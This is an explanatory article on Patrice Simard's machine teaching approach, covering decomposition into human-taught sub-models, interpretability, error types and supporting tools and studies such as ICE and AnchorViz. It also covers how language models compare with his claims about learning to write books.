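# Patrice Simard on understandable AI built from human-taught parts

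## Simard and the idea of machine teaching

Machine teaching is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which a person gives knowledge directly to a learning program, so the program does not have to find all of it in data. In machine learning, engineers usually collect many examples, pay people to label each one with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Patrice Simard, a computer scientist who led the machine teaching group at Microsoft, thinks this leaves much of what people know unused. For example, someone who can recognise a cooking recipe can usually also explain that recipes have a list of ingredients, and that explanation may be as useful as many labels. Simard wants people to break a task into named concepts, teach each one separately and assemble the model from the results, partly because a person can then inspect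 the parts.

*Machine Teaching A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) is the main written statement of the idea. It is a position paper with eleven authors, all at Microsoft, and it contains definitions, principles and anecdotes but no experiments. Simard gave a looser and bolder version in a Microsoft Research podcast interview (2019). The paper and the interview differ most on what learning from labels alone can never achieve.

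### From Bell Labs to Intelus

Simard came to these views as a neural network researcher. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Patrice Yvon Simard* lists a 1991 doctorate from the University of Rochester, with a thesis on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. He then spent eight years at Bell Labs in the group of Yann LeCun, Vladimir Vapnik, Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou. LeCun and Bengio later shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Simard's papers with LeCun, listed in the bibliography dblp, include one on "tangent distance", a way of comparing images that disregards small shifts and rotations. The researchers built in the knowledge that a slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, so the system would not have to learn it from examples.

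Simard moved to Microsoft around 1999, started a document processing group, and later became a chief scientist in the advertising business. About 2012 he returned to the research division to start work on machine teaching. He told Microsoft Research that a product group would have wanted results at once. Bottou, whom Simard had persuaded to join Microsoft by promising "interesting times", co-wrote an early paper from 2014 on letting non-experts build models interactively. In spring 2019 the machine teaching team moved to the product division responsible for Office.

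Simard's stay there was short. According to GeekWire, he left after Microsoft chose to commit further to deep learning, and in November 2020 he co-founded Intelus, a Seattle company of about fifteen people that he funded himself. When Intelus opened its tool for public testing in December 2021, Simard complained that organisations had been "at the mercy of specialists" (IDM, *Intelus Hosts Open Beta for No-Code Automation Platform*). Those remarks are his latest known public statements on the subject. An Intelus press release from February 2022 still lists him as chief executive but does not quote him. ChatGPT appeared that November, and Simard has no known public comment on large language models, so applying his argument to them goes beyond what he is known to have said.

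### What the name means

Simard and colleagues define machine learning research as work that makes the learner, a program, better by improving algorithms. Machine teaching research, in their definition, makes the teacher, who is always a person, more productive at building models. They chose narrow definitions to keep the overlap small, but they admit that some work falls in both fields, such as curriculum learning, in which a model sees examples in a planned order, usually the easy ones first.

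The name also has an unrelated technical sense. Singla and Zhu (2017), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use it for the problem of designing the best training set to make a given algorithm arrive at a target model the teacher already knows. The two senses get mixed up, as when *Know Thy Student* (2022) defines the term in Singla and Zhu's sense but cites Simard's paper for it.

Simard and colleagues want the teachers to be domain experts, people who understand the meaning of a problem. They estimate that the world has tens of millions of domain experts but only tens of thousands of machine learning experts. A paralegal who knows which briefs matter should not need to know how a neural network adjusts its weights. They therefore treat the learning algorithm as something like a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. The teacher writes in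 a "teaching language", and any suitable algorithm turns the result into a working model. They concede that this approach loses some performance, since an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand for a particular machine will always do better.

### Why a few labels can mislead

Simard's favourite illustration is buying a car. Suppose he tries to teach someone his idea of a good car by walking through a parking lot and pointing at good and bad ones. The pupil may conclude that a good car is one whose licence plate has an even second digit, since that rule could fit every car they looked at.

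When there are few labels, an irrelevant property can easily fit them all by chance. With five labelled cars, a yes-or-no property that holds for half of all cars, such as an even second digit, has a one in 32 chance of agreeing with every label. If a program can consider a hundred independent properties of this kind, about three should fit perfectly, and the labels contain no evidence that these are irrelevant. More labels would rule them out, so the problem fades when there are millions.

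People teaching other people take a shortcut by naming the properties to look at, such as a car's price, crash tests and gas mileage. A program that considers only those properties cannot settle on the licence plate. In technical terms, the teacher has shrunk the hypothesis space, the set of functions the algorithm searches, and a few labels may then be enough to pick out the right one. But if the teacher forgets to mention reliability, the program cannot consider it, however many labels it gets, until someone adds it. Simard and colleagues expect teachers to make such mistakes and call them teaching "bugs".

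Simard finds the usual industrial practice ironic. A company writes instructions for its labellers, explaining, for example, that a page is a recipe if it lists ingredients. It sends out the work, gets 50,000 labels back, and then uses an algorithm to recover the instructions from the labels. He would rather put the instructions into the system.

### Five ways to pass on knowledge

The 2017 paper defines the terms for this idea. A concept is a mapping from any example to a label value. For instance, the concept "recipe" maps a web page to one if it contains a recipe and zero otherwise. Teaching means getting a machine to approximate the concept in the teacher's head, and the paper lists five ways to do this.

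A teacher has to find examples before labelling them, which the authors call selection. Someone building a recipe classifier might search a large pool of unlabelled pages for "source of proteins" and discover that there are recipes for insects. Random sampling would rarely turn up such a small cluster. The authors argue that uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the classifier is least sure about, would rarely find it either. If the classifier confidently rejects insect recipes, they won't be selected for labelling. The teacher can do better by combining filters, such as searching for pages that mention nutrition and proteins but get a low score from the current classifier.

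The second way is labelling, the ordinary one. A label pairs an example with the value the teacher gives it for some concept. The value can be "Undecided", because the teacher's idea of the concept may still be changing. Labels are necessary because people do not know how they recognise things. The authors point out that if people did know, they could write the rule as a program and would not need machine learning.

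A schema works at a higher level, as a stated set of relations between concepts, for instance that "tennis" implies "sport", or that "tennis" and "soccer" exclude each other. Each relation applies to every example. If the teacher later decides that golf is not a sport, one change to the schema updates all the labels that followed from the old relation, and nobody has to go back through the pages.

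A feature is a concept that assigns each example a number, which a model takes as input. Engineers can supply templates, such as the logarithm of one plus the number of times that words from some list occur in a document, and the teacher fills in the list, perhaps with car brands. The teacher contributes a sense of which features will work on new data. In a small training set, the word "the" might separate recipes from other pages better than the word "recipe" does, but a person will still choose "recipe". Simard and colleagues claim that features chosen this way are "immune to over-training", meaning that they cannot reflect accidents of the training set, because the teacher chose them without reference to it. That seems too strong, because in the teaching process they propose, the teacher often adds a feature in response to a training example that the model got wrong. The choice therefore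 depends on the training set, although the teacher's general knowledge still protects against choices like "the".

### Decomposition

The authors call the fifth way, decomposition, the highest form of knowledge that a teacher provides. It means expressing a complex concept through simpler ones. If the teacher needs a feature that does not exist, they build a small model, or sub-model, whose output becomes a feature of the larger model. A sub-model can have its own sub-models.

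The authors show with a toy problem why this adds something that labels cannot. The problem has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the target concept is "exactly one of A and B". The model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and answers yes when the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights will work, however many labels the model is trained on. With neither feature present, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold cannot be below zero. A and B must each pass the threshold alone, but then the two together also pass it, when the answer should be no.

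The teacher can then add a third feature, "both A and B". Logistic regression can learn this feature from A and B by setting the threshold higher than either reaches alone. A second logistic regression model then uses all three features, with a weight of 1 each for A and B, a weight of −2 for the new feature, and a threshold of one half. A or B alone scores 1 and passes, while both together score 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and fail. Neither model can solve the problem alone, but together they can when the output of the first is an input to the second.

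Simard and colleagues compare this to Socrates, who taught by asking the right questions. A good question supplies a sub-concept that makes the main one easier to judge. Their larger comparison is with programming. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write Tetris, and whether they could do it within a month. All said yes to the first question, and answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to puzzlement that it would take more than two days. The researchers then asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils in images as well as they could themselves, and most were unsure. The researchers attribute the engineers' confidence to decomposition, since an engineer splits Tetris into scoring, display, input and so on until each piece is easy.

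This is thin evidence, and there is another explanation for the gap. Tetris has written rules, but nobody can write down how they recognise a whisk. Simard and his co-authors base their account of labelling on that fact. Decomposition may well make recognition problems easier, but a teacher has to guess at the pieces. Simard and his co-authors acknowledge this, writing that teachers can only "sometimes" infer how their own concepts work and must learn the skill.

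### Between expert systems and deep learning

In the interview, Simard places machine teaching between two older approaches. The expert systems of the 1980s, large collections of hand-written rules, were "all features, no labels", while deep learning is more or less "all labels, no features". Simard grants that deep learning has been far more successful, but he thinks that neither approach had a good way to decompose a problem and that deep networks have become too complex for people to understand what goes on inside. He thinks machine teaching should use both features and labels. His description of deep learning is a simplification, since a deep network does compute features in its inner layers, though no person chose or named them.

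Simard calls the belief that labels suffice "machine learning behaviorism." Behaviorism in psychology explains learning through stimuli and responses, and the machine version holds that enough inputs paired with their correct outputs can teach anything. Simard and colleagues criticize this belief only mildly in their 2017 paper. They call the results of training end-to-end models (single models that go from input to output with no steps defined by people) impressive, but say the approach is weak where labels are scarce or cases are rare, such as unusual situations in autonomous driving.

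Two years later Simard went further and said that machines would never learn some tasks, such as writing a book, from examples alone. He argued that a machine would not learn to turn a scenario into a book even from buildings full of paired scenarios and finished books, because bad functions vastly outnumber good ones. People can write books because they first learn words, sentences, tenses, metaphor and character development, each skill building on earlier ones.

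Large language models have since learned to write book-length prose without anyone teaching them tense or metaphor as a separate concept. Their training begins with predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, which gives them something to learn from at every word. They did not learn from pairs of scenarios and books, so Simard may have been right that the pairs alone would not be enough. But he was wrong to think that a person had to supply the intermediate skills. In the same interview, Simard said he was kept up at night by the worry that he might be leading people in the wrong direction.

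### Where the authors say teaching is not needed

The paper claims less for machine teaching than the talk of a new paradigm suggests. Simard and his co-authors write that machine teaching is not needed when data is useful without a person's interpretation. They name computer vision, speech understanding, genomics, click prediction and financial forecasting as fields where labelled data is abundant or practically limitless, and where improving algorithms or hardware may be the better strategy. The kitchen utensils example fits awkwardly with this list because it is a computer vision problem.

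Simard and his co-authors think machine teaching suits problems where unlabelled data is plentiful and a person's knowledge of the domain is essential. For example, a start-up that wants to route customer feedback about a new product to the right department has no archive of labelled messages to train a system on. A paralegal may need a single-use assistant to sift hundreds of thousands of briefs. Such problems are small and often short-lived, and their case for machine teaching depends on there being millions of them.

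Simard and colleagues write that end-to-end models and models built from human-taught parts both have important roles and that "they can easily be combined". They do not explain how, but under their definitions any concept that yields a number can serve as a feature, however it is computed. A deep network trained on abundant data could therefore supply one input to a model that a person has otherwise taught by hand. Simard and colleagues accept parts that are black boxes, as long as people can read the hierarchy that connects the parts.

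## The argument that taught sub-models can be inspected

Simard and colleagues think a person can understand a hierarchy of sub-models even if the parts are neural networks whose weights nobody can interpret, because a teacher made each part for a purpose and left a record of the teaching. The record consists of the examples the teacher selected, the labels they gave, the features they chose and the schema relating the concept to others. These form the part's "interface", which Simard and colleagues consider transparent even when nobody can follow the computation inside.

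The word "interface" comes from programming, where it means a description of what code takes in and gives back. A programmer can use a sorting function without reading its code, knowing only that it returns the same items in order. Simard and colleagues want the labels, features and schema of a concept to serve the same purpose.

### The gardening classifier

Their example is a classifier that finds web pages about gardening. A teacher may at first count pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then change their mind because, as Simard told Microsoft Research, such pages mention plants but have more to do with entertainment. If the teacher has labelled every page simply as gardening or not, they must then find and relabel the botanical garden pages. But if they gave botanical gardens a separate label from the start, they only need to change how that concept relates to gardening. The authors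 admit that the extra label, which is there for the teacher, does not help the learning algorithm.

The teacher can also train a sub-model to recognise botanical gardens and feed its output to the gardening model as a feature. They can find examples by filtering a pool of unlabelled pages, as they did to find the insect recipes. The 2017 paper adds a bonsai classifier, whose output should count in favour of gardening.

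Suppose the finished gardening model wrongly accepts a page listing a botanical garden's opening hours. With an end-to-end model, a person would have only one wrong score to look at, but here they can also check the output of the botanical garden part. If that output is low, the part has failed to recognise the page and probably needs more examples like it. If it is high, the part is right and the gardening model gives it too little weight.

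### A part with the wrong name

This kind of diagnosis relies on the botanical garden part detecting botanical gardens. The toy problem from the 2017 paper is small enough to show what happens when a part does not detect what it is named for. In that problem, the answer should be yes when exactly one of A and B is present.

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The sub-model for "A and B" computes A + B − 1.5 and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. With the same weights as before, the top model computes A + B − 2·AND − 0.5 and answers yes if the result is positive. The sub-model has to turn its score into a 0 or a 1 for this to work. If it passed on the raw score, the top model would compute A + B − 2(A + B − 1.5) − 0.5, which simplifies to 2.5 − A − B. That is just another weighted sum of A and B, and it is positive for every input.

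The following extension is not in Simard and colleagues' paper. Suppose the teacher gave the AND part only two labelled examples: "no" when neither feature is present and "yes" when both are. Both labels are correct, but "A or B" fits them as well as "A and B" does. Suppose the part has learned OR. Someone who reads its name, labels and features will find nothing wrong. The table gives the top model's score and answer in each case.

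| A | B | Right answer | Part has learned AND | Part has learned OR | Part has learned OR, top model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −0.5, no | −0.5, no | −0.5, no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5, yes | −1.5, no | 0.5, yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5, yes | −1.5, no | 0.5, yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | −0.5, no | −0.5, no | −0.5, no |

If a part computes OR instead of AND, the top model gets two of the four inputs wrong. A person can find the fault by testing the part with only A present and seeing it output 1 where AND should output 0. A schema stating that "A and B" implies A can also expose the fault, because the part outputs 1 when only B is present. This check needs no new labels.

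If someone then retrains the top model and leaves the part alone, training can arrive at −A − B + 2·OR − 0.5, which is right on all four inputs. The model passes every test of its final answer, although the part called AND still computes OR. In a model this small, a careful reader might notice that "AND" now counts towards a yes when it should count against one. Among hundreds of features, or with a neural network on top, that clue would be easy to miss. A colleague who later reuses the part as AND will get OR, and anyone who corrects it to AND without retraining the top model will bring back the two errors.

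The labels, features and schema therefore show what the teacher meant a part to do, but someone has to test the part to find out what it does.

### Named parts in real networks

Researchers have seen this happen in neural networks with named parts. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied networks that answer a question by running a small program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, a part called "find" should pick out the dogs and one called "filter" should keep the black ones. A part called "count" then counts each group, and the sentence is true if the numbers match.

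The researchers first trained such a network only on whether its final answers were right. They then compared each part's output with what experts had marked as correct in 536 examples. The network answered 71.2% of questions correctly, almost as many as a similar network without named parts (71.7%). But its parts scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for agreement with the experts. In the dog example, "find" missed one of the dogs because it was doing the filtering meant for "filter", and the final answer was still right.

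In Simard's method, each part learns from its own labels, so it should be less prone to this. The experiments give some support for that. Subramanian and colleagues trained "find" and "filter" on labelled objects beforehand, replaced "count" with a simpler part that could not do the others' work, and hid irrelevant words from each part. Agreement rose to 0.47, while accuracy fell to 68.7%. This is an imperfect test of Simard's method, because the object labels came from a different dataset and later training on final answers could still change the parts. Even in the improved network, how well a part worked depended on the object. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so testing it only on dogs would have been misleading.

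Subramanian and colleagues got more encouraging results with a network that answers questions about written passages. Training some of the parts on their own outputs improved agreement without reducing accuracy. In one test, they trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". It scored 78.3 out of 100 with training for the parts and 32.3 without it. So teaching the parts can make the whole model better as well as easier to read, although the researchers found no such benefit on pictures.

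Splitting a network into sections does not ensure that each section specialises. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports experiments in which networks with fairly separate sections could still show almost no division of labour. The sections specialised reliably only when the connections between them were very sparse.

Simard seems to have recognized the need for tests. In an interview with Microsoft Research, he said that a good teacher checks at each level whether the pupil has learned the skill, and that he wanted to make such testing a discipline. This is a better account of what inspection requires than the one in the 2017 paper, which puts less weight on testing. In the paper, Simard and his co-authors say that interpretability comes from looking at a concept's labels, features or schema, and they leave the question of how to judge a model's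 quality for other work.

### Feature completeness

A hierarchy is only useful if teachers can express what they know in it. Simard and colleagues therefore assume "feature completeness", meaning that a teacher can build any concept they want by combining the available features and models, in as many levels as necessary. They require the teaching tool to provide this, so a teacher should never need an engineer to extend it.

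When a model cannot fit its training examples and the labels are correct, the teacher has three options. If the model's features are the same for two pages that the teacher can tell apart, the problem is feature blindness, and the teacher adds a feature that separates them. The feature should be meaningful, unlike a hash (a code computed from a document's text), which would separate almost any two pages but has nothing to do with gardening. If the features are there but the model cannot combine them, as with "exactly one of A and B", the teacher builds a sub-model. If a page is truly ambiguous, the teacher can mark it "don't care" so that nobody wastes effort on it.

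Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) use a more formal version of this idea in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*. They call a set of features sufficient if some set of labelled examples would lead the learner to exactly the right concept. They also show that a teacher can detect insufficient features when the learner gets a correctly labelled training example wrong, provided the learner always fits its training examples when it can. A and B fail this test on the four inputs of the toy problem.

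However, A, B and OR pass it, as the retrained model in the table shows. A teacher who believes that the third feature is AND will see no errors and have no reason to look further. Feature completeness makes the right final answer possible, but it does not ensure that the parts match their names or that teaching will be quick. Simard and colleagues concede that a simple teaching language may require a very large number of sub-models, while one that lets teachers write features as programs would turn them into engineers.

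The assumption also leaves open whether teachers can find the features they need. People often do not know how they recognise things, as Simard and colleagues say of labelling. Someone might see at a glance that a product review is fake without being able to say why. Even if the tool could express the missing feature, this person might never think of it. Meek and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming an idealised teacher who fully knows the target concept.

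A teacher may give a plausible reason that isn't their real one, such as that fake reviews use too many exclamation marks. This does no harm if the feature works, because the goal is to get the right answer, not to copy the teacher's thinking. But it means the hierarchy is not a reliable account of how the teacher judges reviews.

The teacher can also stop decomposing and train the "fake review" part from labels alone. Simard and colleagues allow this because they accept black boxes inside the hierarchy. In the extreme case, the hierarchy has a single part and is an end-to-end model. How much a person can inspect therefore depends on how finely the teacher divides the concept, and Simard and colleagues do not specify how finely it must be divided.

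### Why decomposition makes learning easier

Simard also has a reason for decomposition that is unrelated to inspection. He thinks a machine cannot learn some complex tasks without it. In the car example, a few labels were enough once the teacher had narrowed the set of functions to search. Decomposition similarly breaks a complex task into small searches that each need only a few labels.

Teaching a concept in parts can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs. The answer to each could be yes or no, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. A learner with no preference among them needs a label for all 1,024 inputs, because the answer for any unlabelled input could still be yes or no. Now suppose the teacher knows that the concept is built like a knockout tournament, in which nine parts each combine two features or two earlier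 results. Each part has only four possible inputs, so four labels define it and 36 define the whole concept. However, the teacher has to know this structure and label the intermediate results.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove that labels for intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. One of their problems is a longer version of "exactly one of A and B". The learner sees a string of zeros and ones and must decide whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without knowing which positions are relevant. Neural networks trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments, do very badly at this when they see only the final answers. Wies and colleagues add labels for whether the number of ones is odd in each pair of relevant positions, then in each pair of pairs, and so on. They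 prove that a simple network then learns the task efficiently.

They also prove a more general result under standard assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory. For some tasks, no efficient algorithm that learns only from inputs and final answers can do much better than guessing, but a neural network can learn the same tasks efficiently if it also gets labels for the intermediate steps. Simard was therefore right that a machine that sees only inputs and outputs cannot feasibly learn some tasks. But the proofs do not require the labels to come from a person, and they do not show that writing a book is such a task.

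### Learning to write a book

Simard told Microsoft Research that learning to write a book from pairs of scenarios and finished books would take longer than "the length of the universe", because there are so many bad functions to rule out. This treats a book as a single answer, like the yes or no at the end of the tournament.

Language models learn from books in much smaller pieces. A novel of 100,000 words makes only one scenario-and-book pair, but it gives a model about 100,000 chances to predict the next word from the words before it. To predict well, the model has to learn how tenses work and keep track of who is speaking and who has died. These are the kinds of skills that Simard thought a learner had to acquire first. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that some early models learned from about seven thousand novels. Companies now use far more text and usually train the models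 further on people's judgements of the models' answers.

The resulting models can write at length. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models, many of them from 2025, for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each. The most consistent model, GPT-5-Reasoning, averaged 9,050 words per story. A language model used to check the stories found about one contradiction for every eleven of them, though it may have missed some. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length, and a book is many times longer than these stories. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (October 2025) still described coherent long narratives as beyond language models working alone, although people who steered them were already producing and selling whole books.

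The closest thing to Simard's thought experiment came from Pageshift Entertainment, a company that builds models for writing fiction. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, took about 6,000 public-domain books and used a language model to write a matching prompt for each. They then trained another model to go from the prompt to the book, with plans for the whole story, its chapters and its scenes placed in between. These plans made up 39% of the training text. The model's first chapters scored higher than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all seven of the team's storytelling measures, and higher than those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on four.

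Zierstek and colleagues say they use the plans "to make book-scale generation learnable", which is close to Simard's reasoning. But the plans came from language models that summarised the finished books, not from a human teacher, and the model that learned from them had already been trained on ordinary text. The comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude does not show how much the plans helped, since those models differ from Pageshift's in many other ways.

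The plans are also readable parts of the kind Simard wanted, but the model did not follow them reliably. The first chapters scored 73% for how well they followed their plans, and the last ones tested scored 51%. Zierstek and colleagues consider this too low for dependable book-length writing. Reading only the plan for a late chapter would give someone a poor idea of what the chapter contained.

For tasks that language models can learn from text, the case for human-taught parts depends on how much those parts help people inspect and correct the model.

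## Correcting and maintaining a model built from parts

Simard and colleagues want people to build and repair a model with the same loop. The teacher searches the unlabelled examples for one the model gets wrong, labels it and adds it to the training set, and the program retrains. If the new model fits every training example, the teacher looks for another error. If it cannot fit them all, the training set is no longer "realizable" with the model's features, and the teacher must find out why before going on.

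Suppose a teacher is building a recipe classifier with two features: whether a page names foods and whether it gives quantities. The classifier accepts a caterer's page that offers lasagne for forty people. The teacher labels it "no", but it has the same feature values as real recipes, so no choice of weights can accept the recipes and reject the caterer. The teacher checks the labels and, if they are right, can add a feature for whether the page lists prices. If that is not enough, because some recipes give a cost per portion, the teacher can build a sub-model for "catering" and run the same loop on it. The teacher can also edit the schema, for example by making "catering" and "recipe" mutually exclusive.

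The loop has no natural end. Simard and colleagues find it hard to say when a model is good enough, and suggest that a teacher could pause when time or money runs out.

### Four kinds of error

The right repair for an error depends on its cause. In *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, Meek (2016) sorts all errors into four types. The loop in the 2017 paper, which Meek co-wrote, follows this scheme closely.

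| Type of error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A label in the training set is wrong | Correct the label |
| Representation | No function the program can learn from its features fits the training set | Add a feature or a sub-model |
| Learner | A function that fits exists, but the algorithm did not choose it | Change the algorithm or its settings |
| Boundary | The model had not trained on this example, and gets it right once it has | Add the example |

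Representation errors include both feature blindness and cases like "exactly one of A and B", where the model is too simple.

A program can recognise a boundary error without help by retraining with the new example and checking the result. It can also rule out learner errors by using an algorithm that always fits the training set when some available function does. Meek proves that plain logistic regression has this property, but it can lose it when regularisation is added. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, meant to stop a model from fitting accidents of the training set. With the penalty, a function that gets a training example wrong can score better than one that gets them all right. Simard and colleagues think their loop doesn't need regularisation, because the teacher adds features only when the model needs them.

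No program can reliably tell a wrong label from a missing feature. If two pages have the same feature values and opposite labels, one label may be wrong, or the pages may differ in a way the features don't capture, and only the teacher can tell which. Meek proposes showing the teacher the smallest set of labelled examples that the model cannot fit. For the caterer, two pages are enough. For logistic regression in general, the set never needs more examples than the number of features plus two. "Exactly one of A and B" reaches this limit with two features, since the model can fit any three of the four inputs but not all four. With 70 features, a teacher might have to read 72 pages to find one wrong label.

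Meek assumes that a teacher who sees a wrong label can correct it, though he grants that people are sometimes unclear about the concept they are teaching. His error types cover only errors in a model's final output, so the process of finding and correcting errors can miss a sub-model that does not match its name.

### Finding the errors

Simard and colleagues call finding errors difficult and leave it outside their paper, but Simard also co-wrote a study of a tool for finding them, *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018). The tool shows pages as dots inside a circle. The user places groups of example pages, called anchors, on the rim, and each dot moves towards the anchors whose wording its page resembles. A user who makes an anchor from restaurant menus may notice a few dots near it that the classifier accepts as recipes. The user might open them and find catering pages, which they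 had not thought of.

To test the tool, the researchers damaged a classifier for cooking pages by removing 25 of its 37 features and cutting each of the rest to a single word or phrase. The classifier still fitted all 309 training examples but classified only 75.8% of test pages correctly. Sixteen employees of a large software company then had 20 minutes each to find its errors among about 3,700 unlabelled pages.

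The sixteen people found an average of 40.9 errors each. The researchers retrained the classifier on each page and counted the error as feature blindness if it persisted. Fifteen of the sixteen people had a higher share of these persistent errors among their picks than any automatic method did. Errors made up 47.8% of the pages that uncertainty sampling picked, but cases of feature blindness made up only 8.7% of those pages. This supports Simard's view that the method tends to miss whole kinds of page.

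The result has limits. The researchers had removed so many features that feature blindness caused 94% of the classifier's errors, and such errors may be rarer in an ordinary classifier. The errors people found were also not always the most useful ones. When the researchers put back the 37 features and retrained with each person's pages, all sixteen classifiers beat the one trained with uncertainty sampling, but only three beat those trained with random sampling. The participants had all studied machine learning, and five had doctorates in related fields, so they were not the domain experts Simard has in mind. They also did not repair anything, because their task ended with labelling the errors.

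Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *AnchorViz* with a second study, in which people did build classifiers. In the early stages, those with the display did about as well as those who used the same tool with uncertainty sampling and keyword search. The display group needed fewer labels and chose features that generalised better.

### Explaining what is missing

A teacher who has found an error still has to put into words what the model lacks. Ng, Suh and Ramos, in *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, studied what people teach and where they struggle when they explain to a program how to classify text. Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, give partial results from what appears to be the same study. Twenty people each spent 45 minutes teaching an imaginary system to label documents as "business",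 "food" or both. They wrote their knowledge on sticky notes, and researchers, playing the system, told them what it did and did not understand.

The participants could decompose a concept when something prompted them to. If the "system" did not understand "header", for example, they explained it through font size and the order of the content. But many thought the system followed rules. One instruction was to label a document "Food" if certain keywords appeared more than five times, and participants also used rules to fix wrong predictions. Some dismissed "money" as too general to be useful, although a learning algorithm could combine it with other evidence. People who think of the system this way may leave out useful features. No program learned from the sticky notes, so the study cannot show whether the participants' explanations would have produced a working model.

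### A few hours of teaching

*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) tested the whole process on an early tool of the same name, short for Interactive Classification and Extraction. Members of the research team each picked a topic they knew and built a classifier for it from scratch. They chose which pages to label and wrote lists of related words as features, such as "utensils" and "measurements" for cooking. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard classifier on 330,398 labelled pages, with 10,000 common words and phrases as its features. The table gives each classifier's recall (the share of relevant pages it found) when 80% of the pages it accepted were relevant.

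| | Cooking | Mathematics | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's time | 6.9 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Teacher's labels | 767 | 588 | 406 |
| Teacher's features | 68 | 66 | 32 |
| Recall of taught classifier | 90% | 31% | 43% |
| Recall of standard classifier | 93% | 50% | 82% |

The cooking classifier nearly matched the standard one with about 1/430 of the labels, but the other two fell well short. Classifiers trained on the teachers' labels did better with the standard word features than with the teachers' own word lists. So the teachers chose useful pages to label, but their word lists made the classifiers less accurate.

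The video games classifier missed pages about "clans" because its teacher did not know that players use the word for their groups. The researchers also point out that a list of abbreviations for American states will match every "in" (Indiana) and "or" (Oregon) in a text. An advantage of features that people write is that anyone who reads the list can see this second fault, but reading the games list would not have helped the teacher notice that "clans" was missing.

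A member of the team for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, also used ICE in practice. This person, who was not a machine learning expert, took 135 minutes to build a classifier that recognises compliments such as "Cortana, you are great".

None of these studies compared taught models with end-to-end models on how easily people could understand or repair them. The ICE comparison came closest, but it measured accuracy, and both sides used logistic regression on words. Its teachers wrote word lists rather than sub-models, so it did not test a hierarchy. The researchers say that fewer labels and meaningful features make a model more interpretable, but they did not test this with people.

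### Models nobody can reproduce

Most of the work on a model in commercial use comes after someone has built it. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, a panel host asked the audience for their worst nightmare about such models. A woman answered that the data, the person and the model all disappear, and "we cannot reproduce this." She had seen it hundreds of times at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

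In the process Simard and colleagues describe, outside workers label the examples, an expert picks the algorithm and engineers build the features. Each round takes weeks. The model may then run well for months, until the data changes or a security update breaks the code. By then the people who built it may have changed jobs, and nobody recorded how they collected the data. In the worst case the model keeps running although no one knows whether it works, and "no one wants the responsibility of turning it off". Simard and colleagues call such models machine learning "litter".

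Simard and his colleagues want teams to treat everything a teacher does as source code. Programmers keep code in a version control system, which stores every change and lets them return to any earlier version. A team would save a teacher's labels, features and schema in the same kind of system in a single step, called a "commit", along with a list of the other models they depend on. Each kind of information would have its own file, which makes it easier to merge the work of several teachers. Anyone could then rebuild an old version, as long as the features and training give the same result every time. Neural network training usually involves random choices, so a team would have to record those too.

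Much of this would help with any model, since a team can also save the data, code and settings behind an end-to-end model. Taught parts also let a person read the changes. A colleague can review a commit with ten new labels and a longer word list, but could hardly review 50,000 labels from an outside firm. Simard told Microsoft Research that labels in machine teaching are costly and made on purpose, so they need the care that programmers give to code. He added that the person who starts a project may not be the one who maintains it.

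### Predictability and trust

A retrained model can get examples wrong that it used to get right, and this may not show up in its overall accuracy. If a model is 95% accurate on 10,000 pages before and after retraining, it makes 500 errors each time, but they could be on 500 different pages. Simard and colleagues argue that with an end-to-end model, most people cannot isolate the cause and have to test the whole model again. With separate parts, a teacher can start by checking the part that changed and the models that use it.

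Simard and colleagues discuss this in terms of predictability and quality control, which concern the people who run a model. They do not say that it would make anyone else trust the model, though that is a reasonable inference. A hospital or a bank would have better grounds for relying on a model if it could see what had changed since the last version and which tests the new one had passed. But a tidy history is no evidence that the model is right, and it could make people trust a poor model too much.

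### When one model feeds another

Decomposition creates its own maintenance problem. For their account of litter, Simard and colleagues cite a group of Google engineers who study technical debt, the extra work that building software quickly creates later. In a fuller paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the same group (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) warns about models that take their inputs from other models. They call the underlying principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to weigh its inputs together, so a change in one, even an improvement, can make the model worse by upsetting its use of the others.

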